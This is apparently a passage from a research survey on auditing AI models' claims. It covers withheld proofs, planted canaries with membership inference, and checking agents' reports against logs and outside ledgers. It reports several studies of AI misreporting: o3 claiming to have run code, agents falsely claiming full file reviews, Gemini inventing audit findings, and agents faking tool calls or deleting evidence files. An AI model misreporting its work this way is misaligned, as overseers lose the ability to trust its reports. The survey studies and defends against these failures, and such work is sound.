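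Some questions have only one correct answer. One of the February questions asked whether a certain inequality always holds. If the withheld proof is correct, a report that gives the opposite answer is wrong, however convincing it looks. A report that gives the right answer may still contain an unsound proof, because a model can guess the answer and invent the argument. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a second language model to compare its system's third-batch results with the published answers, and notes that the grades cover only the statements, not the proofs.

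The withheld answer can also be wrong. In the second batch, an expert checked each human proof before the test, and some authors revised their proofs as a result.

### How long a result stays privileged

The First Proof questions can no longer test models on unseen problems because the answers are public. Epoch's test lost much of its value within months, once developers had trained models on the SDPO paper. Each new test requires new unpublished work, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

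A result can also leak before publication. When the February organisers tested their questions on commercial models, they turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they used only services that retained nothing, so they could not test the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance. They also dropped two candidate problems after models found earlier results from which the answers followed easily. Although those answers were unpublished, a model with web access could have worked them out.

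It can be difficult to tell whether a model has already seen a result. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* claimed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a particular paper, but one reader objected that the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. The method for detecting memorisation had probably given a false alarm. A false alarm would lead an auditor to discard a valid test, while a missed case of memorisation would make a model that remembered an answer look as if it had discovered it.

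These limits apply only until the audited model has answered. After that, an auditor can compare the model's report with the result at any time, even once the result is public.

### Separating the answer from the expertise

The judges of these reports were experts, and many also had the withheld results. The studies therefore show that withheld results can help capable people, but not whether a small model with the same results could catch the same faults.

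A direct test would start with reports that frontier models wrote before the results were public. Experts would divide the reports into individual claims and mark each one true or false. A small model and a large one would judge every claim twice, once from the report alone and once with the withheld paper as well. If the small model did better with the paper than the large model did without it, the extra information would have made up for the small model's lower capability. If the large model was well ahead when both had the paper, using the result would require considerable capability.

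The test would need controls. Giving the small model an unrelated paper would show whether any extra reading makes it more likely to reject claims. Giving it the right paper with the main result reversed would show whether its verdicts follow the paper or its own expectations, since graders sometimes disregard the references they receive. The claims should also include correct answers that differ from the withheld ones. The researchers would need roughly 150 true and 150 false claims to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a balanced accuracy of 70% from one of 80%, and more if many of them came from the same report.

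First Proof has already published some of the material, including the human proofs, the AI proofs and the referees' reports for its second batch. *Pseudo-Formalization* blocked its checkers from the First Proof website so that they could not read those reports. The missing condition would give the checkers the human proofs but still withhold the reports. However, that set has only three correct proofs, so wrongly rejecting one would lower a checker's balanced accuracy by about 17 points.

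A small model with the withheld result would probably do well at checking claims that the result directly contradicts, such as a claim that no detector can exist when the authors have built one. It would probably struggle with a long proof that uses a different argument from the withheld one, because the withheld proof would confirm only the final statement and the model would have to follow the new argument unaided. It would also miss reruns like those in Epoch's study unless it had the transcripts.

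## Planted strings and reference models that show what a model has seen

A withheld result is a fair test only if the audited model has never seen it, so an auditor may need to check a developer's claim that the model was not trained on certain data. The model's own answer is weak evidence, since a language model has no list of the documents it learned from. The auditor can instead plant a canary, such as a random string, in the data beforehand and later check whether the model recognises it. Canaries can also test a model's claim to have read a set of documents, because a model that read them should be able to report the planted content. In both cases the auditor's privileged information is random or made up, so a more capable model can't work it out by reasoning.

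### Measuring recognition

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced canaries to measure how much private text a model memorises. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. When given the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number.

Most planted strings leave a fainter trace, which Carlini and colleagues measure with *exposure*. The auditor draws a string at random from a known set of candidates and plants it. After training, the auditor ranks all the candidates by the probability the model gives them. Then

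exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

Suppose there are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, and the model ranks the planted one first. The exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits. If the model had never seen the string, every rank would have been equally likely because the string was drawn at random, so the chance of first place would be about one in a million. A rank of 1,024 gives 10 bits, and an unseen string would rank at least that high about one time in a thousand. The median exposure of an unseen string is 1 bit.

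These odds hold only if the auditor draws the string uniformly at random, and independently of the rest of the training data and of the training process (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*). A news site could meet these conditions by adding a random nine-digit number to each article. But a site that planted 1,000 strings and reported only the highest-scoring one would typically get an exposure of about 10 by chance.

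In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". The trained network ranked it first among a billion candidates and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet the network's most likely first digit was 0, so simply prompting it for the number would have produced the wrong one. Measuring exposure detects traces of training data that ordinary prompting misses, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

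A high exposure refutes a developer's claim that the string was not in the training data. It does not show that the developer lied, or that the developer got the text directly from the auditor's site, since another site may have copied it.

### Why a raw probability is not enough

A model may give a sentence a high probability because the sentence is ordinary English. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model will find "Mary had a little lamb" less surprising than "correct horse battery staple", even if it has seen only the second. With a canary, the unused candidates provide the baseline. A published article has no such set of alternatives, so the auditor needs a reference model trained on similar data without the article. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models:

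score(x) = log₂ P_audited(x) − log₂ P_reference(x).

Suppose the audited model gives an ordinary sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the reference model gives it 2⁻⁴¹, so the score is 1 bit. For a strange sentence, the two probabilities are 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁰, so the score is 30 bits. The audited model finds the ordinary sentence about a million times more likely, but only the strange sentence's score suggests that the model was trained on it.

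The auditor knows that this reference model never saw the text, so can use it to estimate how the audited model would have behaved without that text. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible. A large audited model may give nearly all English a higher probability than a small reference model does, so the auditor also needs scores for similar texts that neither model has seen. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses the original model, before fine-tuning, as the reference, and describes setting the threshold so that the test flags at most 10% of unseen texts.

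Using a reference model clearly improves results on fine-tuned models. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), methods without a reference model had an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple ratio between two models averaged 0.754, and the paper's own method averaged 0.826.

Ordinary text that a model saw once in its original training is much harder to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. Each test used 128 reference models, about half of which had seen each text, and checked which half the audited model resembled more. When the audited model had seen each text once, the AUROC was below 0.7 at every size and 0.553 for the largest model. For one small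 model, training twice on half as much data raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

An outsider cannot run this test on a frontier model, because it requires training similar models with and without the text. Zhang and colleagues argue that the outsider therefore can't know the test's false-alarm rate. Articles from after the model's training are a poor substitute because they cover different events. An unpublished draft doesn't work either, since other people may have quoted and discussed the final article once it was published. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) adds that the method used by Hayes and colleagues loses much of its precision when few of the texts tested were in the training data. The paper recommends using the scores to rank texts, not to judge each one.

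A canary drawn at random avoids most of these problems because the auditor can calculate the odds of a false alarm. Developers may still dispute a positive result by producing a training log that leaves out the text. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge such a log, so the log alone should not settle the dispute.

### Context, company and timing

How strongly a model remembers a canary depends on much more than how often the canary appeared in training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' messages. They added 64 invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In some runs the customer's message also showed the code, and in others it was redacted. They then hid the code and ranked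 it among all 10,000 possibilities, so the highest possible exposure was 13.29.

| Training conditions | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible in the message | 64 | below 1.2 |
| Code redacted | 16 | 13.29 |
| Redacted, every canary equally frequent | 4 | 3.36 |
| Redacted, canaries of mixed frequency | 4 | 13.29 |
| Redacted, early in training | 8 | 3.68 |
| Redacted, late in training | 8 | 13.29 |

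When the code was visible, the model learned to copy it from the message, which didn't require associating it with the customer. If the researchers showed a different code at test time, the model always copied that one. An auditor who planted codes this way could find almost no trace after 64 appearances and wrongly conclude that the model had never seen them.

The effect of other canaries is harder to explain because the mixed runs differed from the others in both the mixture and the total number of canary appearances. A second experiment, with a model that reads screenshots, was cleaner because it kept the tested canaries the same and only added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. Median exposure for canaries that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99. Perhaps the frequent canaries taught the model to link codes to their surroundings, making the rare ones easier to learn.

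The effect of timing depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how much the model changes at each step. The last two rows of the table come from runs with a constant rate. When the rate fell during training, early canaries had a median exposure of 8.76 and late ones 1.32.

These effects change how often an auditor misses a canary, but they do not cause false alarms. Whatever the training schedule, a random four-digit code that the model has never seen has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking first. An auditor can also combine weak results. An unseen code has about a 10% chance of reaching an exposure of 3.36. If 64 codes are drawn independently and the model has trained on none of them, the chance that at least half reach that level is less than one in a trillion.

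In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) compared types of canary planted in a model's original training data. They retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments at once, which together changed 1.8% of the data. The original OLMo-2-1B served as a closely matched reference model without the insertions. Canaries built from rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by model-written text and then random tokens. A rare-token canary's measured risk doubled when it appeared 16 times instead of once.

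For text that appeared only once, the best method added random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Only someone who controls the training can do this, so it could help a developer's internal auditor but not a newspaper. Tests on ordinary text that had appeared once gave no signal.

Bordt and Pawelczyk looked for evidence that their ten experiments had affected one another and found none. They compared whole experiments, not canaries of different frequencies within one experiment, so their finding does not contradict the results on mixed canaries.

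### When the auditor sees only a model's output

Companies sometimes train a model on private records and release only the synthetic text it writes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tested whether canaries still leave detectable traces in that text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries mixed in, and had it write 100,000 new emails. The canaries were also emails, written by a model at a *high temperature*, which makes unlikely words more common. The researchers kept another 3,000 canaries out of training as controls.

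To find traces of the canaries, they trained a fresh copy of Gemma, the *attack model*, on the synthetic emails. They scored each canary by how much more probable it was under the attack model than under the original Gemma, which was the reference model. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the controls, the attack model detected 32.7% of one type of canary that had appeared ten times in training. A simpler program, which counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in the same emails, detected 1.5%.

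Both methods had the same 100,000 emails, so the attack model did better because it was more capable. The canaries had slightly shifted the choice of words across many emails, and the attack model could combine these small shifts, while the counting program mostly could not. But the attack model also needed the reference model and the controls to turn its probabilities into evidence.

When each canary appeared only three times in the training data, the attack model caught 2.4% of them. That rate is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular canary was in the data. But across all 3,000 canaries, the attack model flagged about 72, where chance would give 30, which is fairly strong evidence that the collection was used.

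Canaries made of random tokens scored only 2.4%, even after ten appearances. Mitchell and colleagues had used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts few parameters, which probably left the model unable to memorise such strings. An auditor who planted only random tokens would have greatly underestimated how much the synthetic emails revealed.

Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes hiding rare words, invented claims and unusual code comments in documents, and reports an AUROC of 0.892 over 36,000 trials. These trials were simulations, so the result should not count as evidence about real models. Weinberg trained no models and drew the probabilities from normal distributions, with an assumed shift for models that had seen these canaries. The AUROC shows how well the test would work if those assumptions were true, and more simulated trials would not make them more likely to be true. The same applies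 to the reported AUROC of 0.864 with every document paraphrased.

Some of SIGIL's canaries also lack the guarantee of a random draw. One of them, a claim about a made-up "Weinberg transform", has no fixed list of equally likely alternatives to compare it with, so an auditor cannot calculate the chance that a model not trained on it would rate it as plausible.

### A model that invented its findings

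Planted errors can expose a model that claims to have checked documents it did not read properly. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) altered 150 academic papers. In each one, they misspelled a word, reversed a claim (for example, by changing "robust" to "fragile") and replaced a phrase with an absurd one (for example, "supply chain" with "dolphin choir"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the changes in 60 of the papers and used a program to compare its reports with the answer key.

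| Test | Papers | Planted changes | Changes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 |

In the last test, Gemini returned tables of findings with page numbers and explanations instead of reporting that it had failed. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers. Gemini was supposed to be the auditor, but the answer key allowed a program that could do little more than compare strings to check its work and expose the failure.

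Anyone with the papers could catch a phrase that Gemini invented, such as "telepathic squirrel", by searching for it. Measuring what Gemini missed required the answer key, the list of planted changes. If Gemini had reported that all 48 papers were clean, there would have been no invented phrase to search for, and only the answer key would have shown that the report was wrong.

A model may read a page and still miss a change planted in it. In the two smaller tests, Gemini found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims. Overall it found 21 of 36 changes, or 58%. At that rate it would have found about 84 of the 144 changes in the last test. It found only 4, which suggests that something went badly wrong with its access to the papers or its use of them.

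Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger batches, but the large batches held eight papers each, only one more than the batch of seven in which Gemini had found 15 of 21 changes. Batch size can hardly explain the difference unless all six batches were part of one long conversation. Gemini also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that some fetches may have failed unnoticed. A log of its actions might show whether any did. Either way, Gemini had no basis for the findings it invented.

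The experiment used one model and ran each test once. The absurd phrases were also poor canaries. Of the 60, 37 were "dolphin choir", so a model that had read one paper could have guessed the phrase for many of the others.

A stronger test would put a different random code on each of, say, ten randomly chosen pages and ask the model to report them all. A model that had read only half of the pages would have about a one in a thousand chance of having seen every code. But a model with a search tool might find the codes without reading anything else. Reversed claims are harder to find by searching, though a model that misses one may have read the sentence without noticing the problem. An auditor could use codes to check that the model received the text and reversed claims to check that it understood the text.

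### When a canary does not turn up

A test that finds no trace of some data is weak evidence that the model never saw it. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, and found no sign of them when they made up about one in a billion training sequences. Even 10,000 insertions of a canary raised its exposure only to about 10.

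A failed test is stronger evidence that a document wasn't used if the test usually detects documents that were. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% estimate that the developer used a document, and false alarms are negligible. If the test detects 30% of the models trained on such documents, a failure lowers that estimate to 41%. If it detects 95%, a failure lowers it to about 5%. An outsider seldom knows the detection rate, because it depends on the timing, the learning rate and the other training data. Weinberg's procedure therefore sensibly labels a failed test "inconclusive".

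The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting other canaries in the same training run and checking how many it detects. *RedAct* (2026) plants markers in records of agents' work to detect whether someone trains another model on them. It also recommends negative controls, such as testing a model trained on unmarked records and testing a marked model with the wrong trigger. Without them, an auditor might mistake a response that any model would give for a sign of copying.

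Developers can also remove canaries before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests whether simple statistics can distinguish planted DNA sequences from real ones, because an audit fails if the data holder can filter them out. Text canaries have the same problem, since a string of rare tokens is easy to detect in a trained model but also easy to spot in a document. *RedAct* notes that rewording, removing fixed markers or further training can all weaken the signal. If a filter removes only the string, the test may fail even though the developer trained on the rest of the document. If the filter discards the whole document, the developer's claim not to have trained on it is true.

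A positive result also becomes less informative once a canary is public. The number 281265017 now appears in *The Secret Sharer*, so a model that recognises it may have learned it from that paper. Parekh and colleagues have published their answer key, and a future model trained on it could list the planted phrases without reading any of the 150 papers. An auditor therefore has to keep canaries secret until the test is over and draw new ones for the next.

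## Checking an agent's report against its logs

When a model says it ran a program or sent an email, it describes an event that ordinary software can record. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, in which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. They gathered conversations with the model, some written by people and others by automated agents, and searched the transcripts for recurring kinds of false claim. o3 sometimes claimed to have run the code on its own laptop, or blamed a wrong result on a copying mistake. No log was needed to refute these claims, because the model's list of tools showed that it could not have run anything.

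According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. But three GPT-5.6 models released after the change still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the file reviews they had left incomplete.

### How often current agents misreport their work

That figure comes from a test in which Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to say what the review had covered. Each set fit in the model's context. A program counted a file as read if the results of the agent's tool calls contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention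 the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
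| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok 4.6 made few false claims of full coverage, but its reports usually left the reader to assume full coverage. An auditor who checked only the claims in the reports would miss most of these cases.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Misreporting may be less common on easier work. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce it.

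In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real sessions from SWE-chat. The typical session had 59 logged actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of what a report leaves out is therefore routine, so an auditor needs a rule for which events the report should have mentioned.

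### Matching claims to events

The auditor first splits the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort these into actions ("I edited the settings file"), denials ("I did not change the tests") and outcomes ("all tests pass"). The auditor then checks each claim against the log. A claim about an action requires an entry showing that the action happened. A denial holds if no entry contradicts it, provided the log is complete. A claim about an outcome requires an entry showing that the agent checked it. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files.

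Finally, the auditor looks for logged events that the report omits. Suppose an agent reports that it emailed a contract to Ana, Ben and Chloe. The company's mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email must pass through, has logged four emails from the agent, to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. All three claims match an entry, so the report contains nothing false. The auditor finds the email to Dev only by checking each log entry against the report. If the report had also said that the agent sent no other emails, the entry for Dev would contradict it.

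A model can match a claim to a log entry that is worded differently, but it may also accept claims that the log does not support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used fixed rules for 45% of claims and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for most of the rest. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support and rejected 7 of the 36 that the log did support. Its balanced accuracy was about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

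The small model had the log, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain this result. The claims were probably harder than average, since the fixed rules had failed to match them. Many were also borderline, and 77% received a "partial" verdict when the human check allowed one. Yang and colleagues' detector did far better on claims from the same collection. Nobody tested a larger model on the same 99 claims, so it is unclear how much capability mattered.

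### When the audited party keeps the log

Now suppose the agent's own software keeps the only log of the emails, and that log has three entries. The log agrees with the report, but it would look the same if the agent had sent a fourth email without recording it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a sound rule for judging claims must answer "undecidable" when two possible histories leave identical records but the claim is true in only one of them. A rule is *sound* if it never passes a false claim and never rejects a true one. Because the records are identical, the rule must give the same verdict in both histories. Passing the claim would be wrong in one history, and rejecting it would be wrong in the other.

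Signing the log does not help. A signature can show that nobody has changed the entries since the software signed them, but the fourth email never had an entry. The gateway's log can show whether the email was sent, because the agent's software doesn't write that log.

Even then, the gateway's records may not settle every question. As a teaching example, the paper describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, its records could show that the agent sent the fourth, but not whether anyone had approved it. To check approval, the auditor needs a complete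 list of approvals from a separate server. One unapproved email is enough to refute the firm's claim that it follows the policy, but confirming the claim requires accounting for every email.

Soundness is a strict standard because it allows no errors. If an agent's software misses only one email in a thousand when logging, an auditor who accepts its log will usually be right. But the auditor needs to know that failure rate, and measuring it requires an outside record.

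The paper also assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never adds actions that did not happen. Real logs do not always fit this assumption. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines 2,334 public records of agents handling airline customers' requests. To score an agent, the grading program replayed the correct actions through the same function that logged the agent's actions. As a result, 68% of the records contain the grader's actions. In 58 of these, the agent used no tools, but the record shows the complete correct sequence. If one of those agents had falsely claimed to have changed a booking, its log would have supported the claim.

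### What a record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements for a record. It must show what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether this complied with a given rule and who was responsible, and it must be protected against later changes.

A log can record that an action happened without recording enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "email sent" with no recipient can support a claim that the agent sent an email, but not a claim that it wrote to Ana. A missing field can make a whole class of claims impossible to check, however many events the log contains. The log also needs to record the events leading up to an action. For example, the software might block an email, the agent might reword it, and a person might then approve the second version. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor cannot distinguish this case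 from one in which the email went through without trouble.

Nian and colleagues rank how well logs are protected against changes on four levels. The lowest level has no protection. At the second, the log is *append-only*, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, the log is *hash-chained*, which means each entry is tied to the previous one by a kind of digital fingerprint, and changing one entry breaks the chain. At the highest level, the entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify. The added delay is not a serious obstacle, since checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

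### How faithful existing logs are

A *harness* is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually writes the log too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

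Some of these logs are incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate of 9% is a poor estimate for other harnesses.

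Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in copies of the logs to see whether readers could spot a false record. They also built an outside record, or *ledger*, of the messages between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. A simple program checked the log against the ledger and the ledger against the log.

| Auditor | Evidence | Altered logs caught | Unaltered logs flagged |
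|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Harness's log | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Harness's log | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harness's log | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | Harness's log | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison program | Log and ledger | 97% | 0% |

The models and people judged 115 altered logs and their 115 originals. The program's figures come from a different set, in which it caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented or changed items in 84 unaltered logs. It found missing items in 15 of the unaltered logs, but these were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. On another set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After the researchers saw those logs and added exceptions to the rules, it flagged only one. The zero in the table is more trustworthy because they finalized the rules for that test before the runs began.

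A difference in information explains most of this gap. Before using the alterations, Dai and colleagues made sure that a strong model could not pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side, so the logs contained few clues. Outside evidence let a short program do better than three frontier models. The experiment doesn't show how well a small model would use the ledger, because no model looked for alterations with access to it.

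Where the outside record is made also matters. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the log's messages contained the same false result. The log's record of programs still revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it included each program's exit code, which signals success or failure. An agent that reported a pass on these runs would have been wrong but would not have fabricated anything.

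Agents may tamper with the records themselves. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

The files an agent leaves behind are a poor substitute for a log. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), coding agents worked in projects where planted code could run under the name of an ordinary software module. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13 of these, and some of those 13 reports falsely denied that the code had run. The code left a marker file, but some agents deleted or overwrote it. In another trial the code never ran, but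 the agent happened to save its own report where the marker file would have been. An independent history of file changes distinguished these cases.

### Small models with a logic solver

A small model may fail to combine facts correctly even when it can find each of them in a log. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a logic solver. The model breaks a task's requirements into simple questions about the agent's record. Ordinary code extracts values such as prices and dates, and the model answers the questions that require reading. The system then writes the requirements as logical formulas, and the solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

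One example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a rule that, if the traveller flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The flight and hotel together cost $750, which is within the budget. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the solver rejects the plan. A judge reading the whole record at once might overlook the one-day difference.

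Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on Deceivers, a benchmark in which agents may invent results instead of admitting failure. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as both agents and judges. Half of the records were deceptive, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary model judges scored 78–85% on records from the smallest agent but only 62–71% on records from the largest. FormalJudge scored between 91% and 96%, and remained above 90% even when the smallest model checked the largest model's records.

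A separate comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge with every method. The table gives its accuracy on Deceivers, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen 7B agent | Qwen 72B agent | GPT-4o agent | Gemini 3 Pro agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus judges directly | 71.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Opus gets a structured record | 79.5 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 69.2 |
| Opus writes Python checks | 80.2 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 70.2 |
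| FormalJudge | 96.8 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 89.6 |

The small judge with FormalJudge scored more than 25 points higher on the 72B agent's records than Opus did when judging directly. All the methods worked from the same records, so FormalJudge's advantage comes from using the evidence better.

The solver may contribute little to FormalJudge's improvement. Zhou and colleagues argue that a solver can prove that a rule holds in general, while Python can check only particular cases. But an auditor judging one record has only one case to check, and Python can compare two dates just as reliably. FormalJudge also breaks the task into carefully chosen questions and ignores the agent's explanations, and either of these could account for much of the improvement. Running the same questions and answers through Python would show what the solver adds.

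The labels are another weakness. Three frontier models voted on which records were deceptive, so "accuracy" means agreement with their vote. Opus was one of the three, but when judging directly it agreed with the vote only 61–71% of the time across the seven agents tested. Its verdicts apparently depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether convincing fakes misled the panel.

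Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chooses the wrong requirements or misreads the record. If a small model mistakes a search through test files for a test run, the solver will reason correctly from a false premise.

### A supervisor who sees only text

Without a log, an auditor may have only the model's words. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that no supervisor in this position can reliably verify honesty, however capable the model or the supervisor is.

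Their first theorem concerns a model that has only the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it does not exist, and an honest model should decline to answer. Honesty with a margin of error ε requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for the right response in each world. Because the model has the same question in both, its response probabilities are also the same, which would require

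P(correct answer) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε).

If ε is below ½, the right-hand side is more than 1, which is impossible. With a 10% margin, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that the model is the same in both worlds, so the theorem applies only if training has not made the model's weights differ between them. They could differ if the training data included the study in the world where it exists.

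The second theorem allows the model to look things up, but limits the resources the supervisor can use for checking. If checking an invented answer would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward in each. Mason and Anand conclude that training on these rewards cannot teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. This is convincing if the supervisor can never check anything relevant. But the theorem does not rule out that a supervisor could train the model on questions that are easy to check, and that the model might then stay honest on questions that are too hard to check.

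The assumptions behind Mason and Anand's result fail for many claims about actions, because an auditor with a log sees more than text and can search it for a test command with almost no effort. Mason and Anand accept that their result doesn't cover systems that expose such records. The difficulty returns if the agent's software writes the log and can leave things out, because two different histories can again look identical. It also returns for an outcome such as "the bug is fixed" if the log contains no relevant test. The auditor can then run a test, but for some claims this may exceed the budget.

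As an alternative to logs, Mason and Anand propose using the probabilities a model computes as it writes. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They gave four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions that had answers and 100 that did not, such as questions about invented people. Entropy distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because they tended to be more confident when they were making things up.

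Entropy can also help a supervisor decide which answers to check. With no checking, 75.8% of answers were acceptable. When the supervisor could check 30% of them, choosing the longest ones raised this to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%, a modest improvement over choosing by length. Entropy was misleading on citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. Looking up the cited sources as well raised the figure to 91.8%.

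These results concern factual questions, and none tests whether entropy can distinguish an action an agent took from one it invented. A model could produce a common phrase like "All tests pass" with low entropy whether or not it had run the tests. Many providers also withhold token probabilities, so an outside auditor may find a gateway's log easier to obtain than the signals Mason and Anand recommend.

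## Auditing games that vary what the auditor may see

An auditor can use a log to refute what an agent says about its work, but some faults never appear in the agent's reports, such as an objective that the model acquired in training and denies having. Researchers practise finding these faults with *auditing games*. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective is. Because the trainers know the objective, they can grade every team's findings, which nobody can do for a model whose faults are unknown. The trainers also decide what each team may see, so researchers can use a game to learn how much a particular kind of access helps.

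### Four teams and one hidden objective

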